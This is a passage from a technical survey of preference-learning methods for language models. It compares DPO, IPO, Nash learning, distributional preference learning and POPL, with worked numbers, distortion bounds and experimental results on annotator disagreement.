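The two-stage method has some protection that DPO lacks, because developers usually stop fitting the reward model while its scores are still moderate, so β acts on finite numbers. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, partly to restore this kind of protection to direct training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarises the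 IPO paper's argument that the learned reward function is an important source of regularisation, which DPO loses by skipping the reward-modelling stage.

IPO trains the policy to maximise the probability that its response would beat one from a fixed source, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. This probability replaces the reward on the log-odds scale that DPO uses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes DPO and IPO as members of one family, in which DPO transforms the probability q of winning into log(q/(1 − q)) and IPO leaves it unchanged. On the log-odds scale, going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much as going from 50% to 91%. On IPO's scale it adds less than one percentage point, so the policy gains little from pursuing near-certainty if that increases the KL penalty.

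For each label, the IPO loss is (h − 1/(2τ))², where h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. With τ = 0.1, each label's target for h is 5. If annotators split 80/20 on a pair and h is measured for the majority's response, 80% of the labels have a target of 5 and 20% have a target of −5. The squared loss is minimised at the average target, 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, so training multiplies the odds of the majority's response by e³, or about 20. In general, h = (p − ½)/τ, where p is the share of labels that favour the response, so h never exceeds 1/(2τ).

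| Share preferring y | DPO odds, β = 0.1 | IPO odds, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 80% | 1,048,576 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 99% | about 10^20 to 1 | 134 to 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 148 to 1 |

The comparison somewhat favours IPO, because τ and β multiply penalties on different scales. DPO would also give about 20 to 1 on the 80/20 pair with β = 0.46, and IPO with τ = 0.01 would give about 10^13 to 1. However, no choice of β gives DPO the upper limit that IPO has on unanimous pairs. IPO also does not match the annotators' odds on every pair. With τ = 0.22, it gives 4 to 1 on an 80/20 pair and 1.6 to 1 on a 60/40 pair, which is close to the annotators' odds, but it gives only 8 to 1 on a 95/5 pair instead of 19 to 1.

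Most public datasets have one label per pair, and IPO treats each of those pairs as unanimous. Its target is a change of 148 to 1 in whichever direction the annotator chose. This limit still keeps the margins from growing without bound, the way they do in DPO.

Limiting how far the odds can move also preserves the reference model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the rejected response by a factor of more than e^(1/(2τ)), a policy can reach an IPO loss of zero and still rank the pair wrongly. When τ = 0.1, that factor is 148. If annotators split 80/20 on a pair, the minority's response stays ahead at the same τ when the reference model favours it by a factor of just over 20. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses, not the probability of either.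 Both can therefore become rare, as in the DPO solutions that Fisch and colleagues described.

With more than two responses, the sharpness of an IPO policy also depends on which responses annotators compare. Chen, He and colleagues prove that sampling good responses more often can widen the gap between the best ones, even when the preferences fix their order regardless of sampling. For example, suppose a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and −5 describes the annotators. With τ = 0.1, an even reference model and equal sampling, IPO produces the best response 4.7 times as often as the second-best. If the worst response makes up only 10% of the samples and the other two 45% each, the ratio rises to 8. Both good responses beat the bad one more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with it barely distinguish them.

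### Nash learning from human feedback

IPO measures a policy against a fixed source of responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces this source with an opponent that can be any policy. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every opponent. When both players use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching to another. The probability that y beats y′ is the share of a population who prefer y, so the method doesn't need a score for each response.

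Developers add a KL penalty for both players, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. With a penalty of strength τ, it satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ),

where P(y beats π) is the average probability that y wins against a response from the policy itself.

For two responses, this protects a minority no more than IPO does. The majority's response has an advantage of p − ½ whatever the opponent does, so an 80/20 split with τ = 0.1 again multiplies the odds of that response by about 20. Without a penalty, the policy always produces the majority's response, even if the majority is only 51%.

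The method behaves differently from a pooled reward model when there are more than two responses. In the earlier cycle, where majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the unpenalised equilibrium produces each response a third of the time. In the example where b wins the Borda count, 60% of annotators prefer a to each alternative, so the unpenalised equilibrium always produces a. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) identifies the procedure with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses a probability distribution over the options instead of a single winner.

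Nash learning usually requires a more complicated training process, because the opponent changes as the policy does. Calandriello and colleagues found a simpler method, in which a developer runs IPO on pairs of responses drawn from the current policy and keeps drawing new pairs as the policy changes. Training can then stop only at the Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. The same change to DPO does not generally lead to that equilibrium. With two responses, the IPO and DPO policies trained this way match only if annotators split 50/50.

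### How much average utility each method can lose

Anonymous labels are not enough to recover average utility in general, but we can still measure how badly a method might do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) adapts a measure from voting theory called distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 3 means that people could end up with as little as a third of the achievable average utility.

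The theorems assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness κ, and that labels are unlimited. They set a maximum KL divergence from the reference model instead of penalising distance from it, and the paper proves that the two forms lead to the same policies. For large κ, the bounds are approximately as follows.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
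|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF or DPO | Between κ and κ²/4 | At least exponential in κ; unbounded under some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| Any method, with one label per person | At least κ/2 | At least κ/2 |

The bottom row reflects how little information labels carry about the strength of people's preferences. Suppose κ = 4.6, so someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time. About 2.3% of people have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response. The rest have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for every other response. The small group nearly always chooses a and the large group very slightly prefers the alternatives, so when the groups are combined, every comparison comes out at 50%. The labels therefore don't distinguish a from the other responses, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of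 any other.

The proof that Nash learning does no worse than this uses two straight lines. The logistic curve is steepest at the centre, where a small difference in utility u changes the probability of winning by κu/4. Over the full range, a utility difference of 1 changes it by only σ(κ) − ½. For κ = 4.6 these slopes are 1.15 and 0.49, and they give

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ 1.15 × (average utility of x) − 0.49 × (average utility of y).

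Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times the Nash policy's.

Without a KL limit, standard RLHF produces a policy that always gives the response with the highest Borda count. This count compares a response only with the responses in the data, so Gölz and colleagues have to compare the winner with the average response in the data, and then that average with the best response. They therefore use the two lines twice, which squares the factor. At κ = 4.6 the bound is 5.5. The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. In the worst case,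 the top model could give users about κ times less utility on average than another model on the list.

The exponential result for RLHF with a KL limit comes from a mismatch between the responses in the data and the responses the policy is allowed to produce. The numbers below fit the paper's construction with κ = 10.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
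| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response c is 25,000 times as common in the data as a or b, so nearly all the labels on a and b come from comparisons with c, which both almost always lose. But the tiny group chooses b over c, so b beats c slightly more often than a does. The fitted reward model therefore ranks b above a, even though 73% of direct comparisons between them favour a. This error would be harmless if the policy could produce c, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never produces c and splits its probability evenly between a and b, a moderate KL limit leaves the policy a real choice only between those two. RLHF then chooses b, whose average utility is 0.0002, over a, whose average utility is about 0.1, which reduces average utility by a factor of about 500.

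Nash learning avoids the error because its opponent is under the same KL limit. If neither player can produce c, comparisons with c hardly matter, and a beats b directly.

The construction is extreme, and the damage depends strongly on κ. At κ = 4.6, the loss in the same kind of example is a factor of about 6. The construction also needs training data that look very different from the reference model's own output. Developers often collect comparisons of responses from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues have no exponential result for that case. They know only that the distortion can reach about κ, and leave open how much worse it can get. They also prove that if a developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing each independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any fixed κ, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

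A method with low distortion guarantees reasonable average utility, but it can still give a minority nothing. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, 20% prefer the other, and all feel equally strongly, always producing the majority's response maximises average utility, so a method with a perfect distortion of 1 would do that. Max-min training instead maximises the utility of the worst-off group, and it needs some way to tell the groups apart.

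## Controlled experiments with known groups

Developers who have only anonymous labels can't tell which annotators agree with each other, so they can't check whether a model has learned what each group wants. Researchers can check this by creating the groups themselves. They decide what each group prefers, hide group membership during training, and compare the result with the preferences they chose. Researchers have tested two methods this way on some of the same tasks. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each response a distribution of scores. Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps a population of complete models.

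### Distributional preference learning

The spread of a DPL distribution is meant to represent how much a response's score depends on hidden context, such as who is judging it. This differs from uncertainty from limited data, which would vanish with unlimited labels.

In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for each response, and the score follows a normal distribution. If the scores of a and b are independent draws, the loss for a label that favours a is

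−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Suppose the means differ by 1. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of labels will favour a. If one of them rises to 3, the prediction falls to 62%. An ordinary reward model can lower its prediction only by moving the scores closer together, whereas DPL can also widen a distribution.

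Comparisons with other responses help to determine whether a small difference in means or a large spread fits better, because a wide distribution brings all of a response's comparisons closer to even. But if a response appears in only one pair, as in most public datasets, the data for that prompt can't distinguish the two, and the network's shared weights determine which one the model predicts.

The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The predicted share of labels preferring a to b is the probability that a draw from a's distribution exceeds a draw from b's, with ties counted as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small bonus for spreading the probability out to stabilise training, so this version is explicitly regularised.

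DPL also provides a measure of hidden context across a whole dataset:

r² = variance of μ(a) across responses / (variance of μ(a) across responses + average of σ(a)²).

If the means have a variance of 3 and the average σ² is 1, r² is 0.75 and, under the model, hidden context accounts for the remaining quarter of the variation.

To avoid responses that some people may strongly dislike, developers can rank responses by a low quantile of each response's distribution rather than by its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 0.01 quantile, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets −2.5, while one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −1.2, so the second response ranks higher despite its lower mean.

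These numbers have no natural unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that the predicted labels stay the same if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to every mean. Neither change affects r² or the order of the quantiles, but rescaling changes the variances, so a developer can't compare raw variances from two separately trained models.

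DPL learns from the same anonymous labels as a pooled fit, so it can't always identify average utility either.

### One selection in POPL

The case for POPL rests on the theorem that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal, which can fail when groups label different pairs. The method searches for Pareto-optimal models with lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing:

1. Start with a population of random candidates, which can be reward models or policies.
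2. Put all the preferences in random order.
3. Take the preferences one at a time and discard every candidate that does not satisfy the current one.
4. If no remaining candidate satisfies a preference, skip it and keep them all.
5. Stop when one candidate remains. If the preferences run out first, pick one of the survivors at random.
6. Copy the chosen candidate into a new population, restore the old one, and repeat from step 2 until the new population is full.
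7. Add random noise to the new candidates' weights and begin the next generation.

Because of the skipping rule, whichever of two contradictory preferences comes earlier in the order takes priority.

An invented example with four candidates shows how a selection works.

| Candidate | Reply to a complaint | Comments on a draft | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Polite | Polite | Accurate |
| Blunt | Blunt | Blunt | Accurate |
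| Mixed | Polite | Blunt | Accurate |
| Careless | Polite | Polite | Inaccurate |

Suppose one group wants politeness on both prompts and another wants bluntness on both. Each group labels each prompt once, and a fifth label favours accuracy. In one random order, the label for polite comments on the draft comes first and removes the blunt and mixed candidates. The label for a blunt reply to the complaint comes next, but the algorithm skips it because neither remaining candidate satisfies it. The accuracy label then removes the careless candidate, which leaves the polite one.

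The polite and blunt candidates each win in three-eighths of all possible orders, and the mixed candidate wins in a quarter. The careless candidate never wins, because the polite candidate satisfies every label the careless one does, plus the accuracy label.

If each group instead labels only one prompt, one preferring politeness on the complaint and the other preferring bluntness on the draft, the mixed candidate satisfies all three remaining labels. Lexicase selection therefore always picks it over both groups' favourites, for the same reason that the theorem fails.

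Lexicase selection uses only the sign of each margin, so a large margin on one preference can't make up for failing another, as it can when a developer compares log-likelihoods. Minorities also keep some influence. If seven labels favour one response and three favour the other, a dissenting label comes first in 30% of orders, so candidates that agree with the dissenters can fill about 30% of the places if they are otherwise equally good.

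The selected candidates are Pareto-optimal only relative to the current population. If random noise never produces a model that suits some group, selection can't find one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't use gradients. In their experiments, they change only the last layer of each network, which keeps the search manageable.

### The synthetic task

Both papers use a task in which each response is a number a between 0 and 1. The hidden context z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the utility is a if a is below 0.8 and 2az otherwise. The two groups therefore have the same utility for responses below 0.8. For responses of 0.8 or more, the group with z = 1 has a utility between 1.6 and 2, and the group with z = 0 has a utility of 0. The average utility is a for every response, so a = 1 is best on average.

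Borda count gives a very different ranking. If the same annotator judges both responses in a pair, the Borda count is a + 0.1 when a is below 0.8 and (a + 0.1)/2 when a is 0.8 or higher. It rises to almost 0.9 as a approaches 0.8, drops to 0.45 at a = 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at a = 1. A pooled fit that follows Borda count would therefore rank the response with the highest average utility (a = 1) equal to the response at a = 0.45.

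| Method | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| Pooled fit | One set of scores that closely followed Borda count |
| DPL | Narrow distributions below 0.8 and wide ones above it |
| Bayesian reward extrapolation | The utilities of the group with z = 1 only |
| POPL | The utilities of both groups |

DPL correctly identified where annotators disagreed, but its distributions don't show that the people who value a response of 0.85 are the same people who value one of 0.95.

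Bayesian reward extrapolation, or B-REx, samples many reward functions, each in proportion to its probability given the labels. It assumes that every label comes from one reward function through the Bradley–Terry model, with a choice sharpness of κ = 10. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute the missing group to this assumption. The two groups' true utilities agree with almost the same share of the pooled labels, 83% for z = 1 and 82% for z = 0 with ties counted as half. But a posterior multiplies the probabilities of all the labels, so small advantages accumulate. An average advantage of 0.01 in log-likelihood per label gives odds of nearly 800 million to one after 2,048 labels. Sampling from a posterior represents uncertainty about which single function is right, and that uncertainty disappears with enough data even if people still disagree.

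POPL found both groups without group labels, using a population of 100 over 100 generations. The researchers did need labels to choose the right member of the population for each group. They made each choice using a further set of preferences from that group alone, 2% of the size of the training set. A developer with fully anonymous data could produce the population but couldn't match its members to people.

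### Why persistent identity matters

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that DPL loses "persistent annotator identity", meaning that one person's hidden context affects all of their judgements. DPL stores a separate distribution for each state or response but does not record how these distributions are linked.

Their example has three states, A, B and C, that an agent can pass through. Suppose one group assigns them utilities of 1, 1 and 0, and an equally large group assigns them 0, 0 and 1. Going through A and B gives the first group a total of 2 and the second group 0, whereas going through B and C gives each group 1. DPL assigns all three states the same utility distribution, half at 0 and half at 1, so the two routes look equally fair. The routes can be distinguished by using a population that contains both groups' reward functions.

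The objection matters most when rewards accumulate over several steps. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply when a language model gives a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its distribution. By the same reasoning, it would apply to a long conversation or a multi-step task, where every part of the outcome affects the same user.

Even in single-response training, the DPL loss draws the two scores in a comparison independently, which ignores the fact that the same person judges both responses. In the synthetic task, when both responses are above 0.8, the group that values them always prefers the larger and the other group chooses at random, so the larger wins 75% of the time. If DPL had exactly the right distribution for each response, it would predict only 62.5%. The correct distributions therefore don't maximise the likelihood on these pairs,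 even with unlimited data.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues changed the original code to keep the annotator's identity constant within each preference, which suggests that the earlier version could draw the hidden context separately for the two responses. Labels made that way would fit DPL's assumption of independence better than real people's labels would, which affects how to read the synthetic result.

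### Two doors and a robot arm

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a small grid world to test POPL on tasks with several steps. An agent must reach a goal as fast as possible through either a top door or a bottom door, and each group prefers a different door. No route lies halfway between the doors, so a compromise can't partly please both groups.

The researchers worked out the best policy for each group and used it to label pairs of short stretches of behaviour, preferring the stretch whose actions were more probable under that policy. They then compared POPL with MultiCPL, which runs Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning many times to produce 500 policies. Both methods began from the same kind of pretraining, changed only the last layer and used roughly the same computing time. For each group, the researchers selected the ten best policies from each population. POPL's population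 included policies for both doors, while MultiCPL's served only one group.

The robot task came from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One group wanted safe movement, with a penalty for how fast the joints turned, and the other wanted fast completion, with a penalty for every time step before the goal. Each group also gave the other's aim a hundredth of the weight it gave its own. Over ten random seeds, POPL's best policy for each group tended to score higher than MultiCPL's, and so did its best compromise between the groups.

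MultiCPL is a weak baseline in these tests. It trains every copy on the same pooled preferences with the same objective, so nothing pushes the copies towards different groups. Scoring each population by its best member also favours methods that produce variety. The experiments show that lexicase selection can preserve two incompatible aims in one population, but they don't test the objection about identity, because neither experiment includes DPL.

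Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They trained pooled models and DPL on labels from simulated users who wanted an agent to go to different places in a maze, or a robot arm to put a box in different positions. DPL correctly gave high variance to the disputed outcomes but could not recover each user's rewards. Policies trained with the pooled and DPL rewards went to the wrong goal in the maze and chose a position at random for the box. These failures are consistent with the objection, but a single policy with no information about its user would fail some users however well it had learned their rewards.

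### Helpful and harmless labels

The language-model experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Because the original prompts revealed which standard applied, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. Models trained on one set of labels made two passes over their data and models trained on both made one, which kept the number of training steps similar. For the main test, they took 187 pairs of one harmful and one safe response and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

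Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues added B-REx and POPL in 2024. They changed only the last layer of the reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained. For POPL, this took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They then sampled 100 reward functions from a final population of 1,000 and scored each response by the average or the 10th percentile across those 100 functions.

| Model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
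|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled model | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| B-REx, mean | Both | 28.3% | 67.5% |
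| B-REx, 10th percentile | Both | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL, mean | Both | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile | Both | 15.0% | 65.7% |

The pooled model's rate of 25.1% is close to the midpoint between the rates of the two models that each learned one standard. Compared with training on helpfulness alone, pooling reduced harmful choices by about half and lowered helpfulness accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

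Learning a distribution helped only when Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the low quantile, which lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points relative to the pooled model. When they ranked responses by their means, both versions of DPL preferred the harmful response more often than the pooled model did.

POPL improved on the pooled model even without a low quantile. Selecting reward functions by individual preferences is a more likely cause than averaging many of them, because B-REx also averages many and did slightly worse than the pooled model. No experiment isolates the effect of selection.

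The test set is too small to show whether low-quantile categorical DPL or low-quantile POPL is better. On its 187 pairs, DPL preferred the harmful response 25 times and POPL 28 times, a difference of 1.6 percentage points, while sampling error alone is about five points either way at these rates. The gap between the pooled model's 47 harmful choices and categorical DPL's 25 is much harder to attribute to chance. Neither paper's table gives the variation between training runs. The figures for the pooled model and DPL are identical in both papers, so the second paper isn't a replication of the first.

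The two low-quantile scores also measure different things, since DPL uses the 1st percentile of one fitted distribution and POPL uses the 10th percentile of 100 separate functions. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues subtracted each function's median score to put the functions on a common level, but this leaves differences in scale. Lexicase selection can't correct these differences, because multiplying all of a function's scores by ten doesn't change which preferences it satisfies. A function with a large scale can therefore dominate the average or the percentile.

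### When a low quantile hurts a minority

Ranking by a low quantile worked here because the responses on which the two standards disagreed were the ones the researchers wanted the model to avoid. Advice about the Pell Grant divides people too. Suppose other content has a utility of 0 for everyone, while grant information has a utility of −1 for the 80% of students who are well off and 10 for the rest. Its mean utility is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 4.4. Even if DPL learned both numbers exactly, the 0.01 quantile of the normal distribution would be about −9, so the model would avoid mentioning the grant, although nobody in this example loses more than 1. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the strong approval of poorer students lowers the quantile as if it were evidence of a large risk.

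Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, make the related criticism that the mean-and-variance version can't represent two camps with different opinions, because a normal distribution has only one peak. In one dataset with repeated human ratings, they found separate clusters of helpfulness ratings for 28% of the responses. Categorical DPL can represent two camps, within the limits of its fixed set of scores. If it learned the distribution exactly in the Pell Grant example, its 0.01 quantile would be −1, which is far more accurate but would still rank the grant below other content.

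### Detecting hidden context with r²

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether r² would reveal that the combined data contained two standards.

| Labels used | r², mean-and-variance DPL | r², categorical DPL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the combined labels, as expected if DPL detects the planted context. But a single r² value is hard to interpret without a comparison. A value of 0.53 corresponds to two mixed standards in the mean-and-variance column and a single standard in the categorical column. The bonus for spreading out probability may explain some of the difference between the columns, since it widens the categorical distributions whether or not people disagree. A developer with only pooled data would have one r² value and no separate datasets to compare it with.

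The harmlessness labels also have a lower r² than the helpfulness labels, although the researchers didn't build different groups into either set. People may disagree more about harm, or may label it less consistently. DPL can't distinguish these explanations, because its variance includes every influence on the labels that isn't in the model's input. The relabelling added another, since some labels in the combined data came from people and others from GPT-3.5.

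### Later tests of DPL

Later researchers have tested DPL on other data and newer models. Poddar and colleagues built a dataset called UltraFeedback-P from responses that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. One simulated user always prefers the more helpful response and another the more honest one. A version with four users adds one who chooses by instruction-following and one who chooses by truthfulness. Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the comparison with two Llama 3 models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The table gives the share of users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

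| Test | Types of user | Pooled model | DPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Poddar and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 47.2% | 49.5% |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.7% |

DPL did about as well as the pooled model in every row, which isn't surprising because it makes the same prediction for every user. When two equally common types of user disagree about a pair, any such method is right for one and wrong for the other. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs that all users agreed on, so accuracy should be near 50% in their two-user tests. Models that also received some of the same user's other labels did better, reaching 76.4% in the Llama-2 test. This kind of accuracy can't show whether DPL's variances are correct or whether its low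 quantile avoids harm.

Fang and colleagues looked at the variances more directly by training an ordinary reward model and a mean-and-variance model on four datasets in which people or AI judges had disagreed. With Llama-3.2-3B, the mean-and-variance model scored 73.2% on RewardBench after training on one dataset, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary model. After training on another, it scored 78.7%, compared with 79.4%. Its fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the variance did not measure disagreement alone.

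Their remedy supplies the missing scale by adding two labels to each response, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. Accuracy on the same two tests rose to as much as 82.1% and 83.8%. However, the extra labels came from a strong reward model and from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from information about quality that those models supplied, and the variance need not match disagreement among people.

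### What planted groups cannot show

In these experiments, researchers choose the number of annotator groups, give each group a consistent rule, and make sure the rules conflict. This tests whether a method can find a division that exists, but it can't show that real annotators divide in the same way. Real opinions may vary gradually, and two people who agree about politeness may disagree about length.

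Most of the planted groups were also the same size, which makes them easier to detect. Suppose two groups differ by a fixed amount in their utility for a response. If the groups are equal in size, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference. If one group makes up only 5% of the population, the variance is less than a fifth as large, so DPL has a much weaker signal. Small groups are also difficult for POPL. When a group supplies 1% of the labels, one of its labels comes first in about one selection in a hundred. With a population of 100 candidates, there is about a 37% chance that no selection in a given generation starts with one of that group's labels, and a candidate that suits only that group could easily disappear. The experiments with equal groups don't test how either method handles small groups.

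The amount of data per person is another artificial feature. *CoPL* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback-P doesn't reflect settings in which many users each label only a few pairs. Its experiments therefore spread the labels over 10,000 simulated users, with eight labels each in the two-group version. This is closer to how a public chatbot might collect feedback, but the users still belong to equal-sized groups whose rules come from AI scores.

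Simulated users also apply their rules without getting tired, misreading a response or changing their minds. Researchers need repeated judgements of the same responses, and a record of who made each judgement, to learn how much of the disagreement in real labels is stable.

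## Measurements on real annotators' labels

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied real disagreement in two existing datasets. It released every annotator's label, whereas the datasets' creators had published only a combined label for each pair.

### How often people disagree, and about what

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
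| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| Judgement | A slight or significant preference, or a tie | A score from 1 to 5 for each response |
| Disputed pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

A pair counts as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The difference in format may explain part of the gap between 39% and 24%, because people who score responses separately can easily give both the same score, whereas people who compare them directly are encouraged to choose one. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who download it get data with much of the conflict already removed.

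To find out what annotators disagreed about, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
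| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not from annotators' mistakes. The table supports this less firmly than it may seem to, because they inferred the causes by reading the pairs and give no matching figures for undisputed pairs, which may differ in length and format just as often. The three classifiers also agreed only moderately with one another, with a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.6.

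### Margins on disputed pairs

In the exact calculation, the best margin was 0.85 for a 70/30 split and unlimited for a unanimous pair. A reward model that could recognise disputed pairs would therefore give them smaller margins than undisputed pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority's label for each pair and another on every annotator's label, then scored 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref. The table shows how often a model's output marked a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one. Guessing would give 50%. If a model gives each response a single score, a smaller gap between the two scores counts as a sign of dispute.

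| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 43.8% | 48.9% |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 49.4% | not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 40.0% | not tested |
| DPL, mean-and-variance version | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| Revised mean-and-variance model | 61.5% | 58.2% |
| Classifier that predicts the spread of ratings | not tested | 64.8% |

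No single-score model did better than guessing, and training on every label made no real difference. On MultiPref, three of the four models tended to give slightly larger margins to disputed pairs than to undisputed ones.

The same models did have lower confidence on ties. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 79% in the response it favoured when annotators agreed, and 66% when most of them called the pair a tie. Tied responses probably resemble each other, so their scores are close. Disputed responses often differ in some obvious way, such as length. If the score depends on that feature, the two responses will get different scores even when annotators disagree about whether the feature is good.

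Zhang and colleagues describe the models' choices on divisive pairs as decisive, but the model trained on every label had an average confidence of only 67% even on undisputed MultiPref pairs. That is a margin of about 0.7, which would be right for a pair that split people two to one. If the model treats disputed pairs much the same, as they report, its confidence is too high for even splits, about right for two-to-one splits and far too low for pairs on which everyone agrees.

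The exact calculation also assumes that the labels on a pair are part of the training data. These test pairs were new, so a model had to judge from the text alone whether annotators would disagree. The results show that reward models fail to predict disagreement, but not how well the same models matched the split in labels on their training pairs. The training was also not fully unregularised, because the researchers used LoRA for at most ten passes over the data, checked each model every quarter of a pass and kept the best version.

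The lower rows of the table show that the text holds some clues to disputes. DPL detected disputes a little better than chance but predicted individual labels badly, with an accuracy of 53% on MultiPref against 65% for the ordinary model trained on the same labels. The revised version, which also learns from ties and the strength of each preference and allows the two responses' scores to be correlated, matched the ordinary models' accuracy. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly found, on four datasets including these two, that a group of about six weak reward models predicted the share of annotators choosing each response more accurately than any single deterministic reward model.

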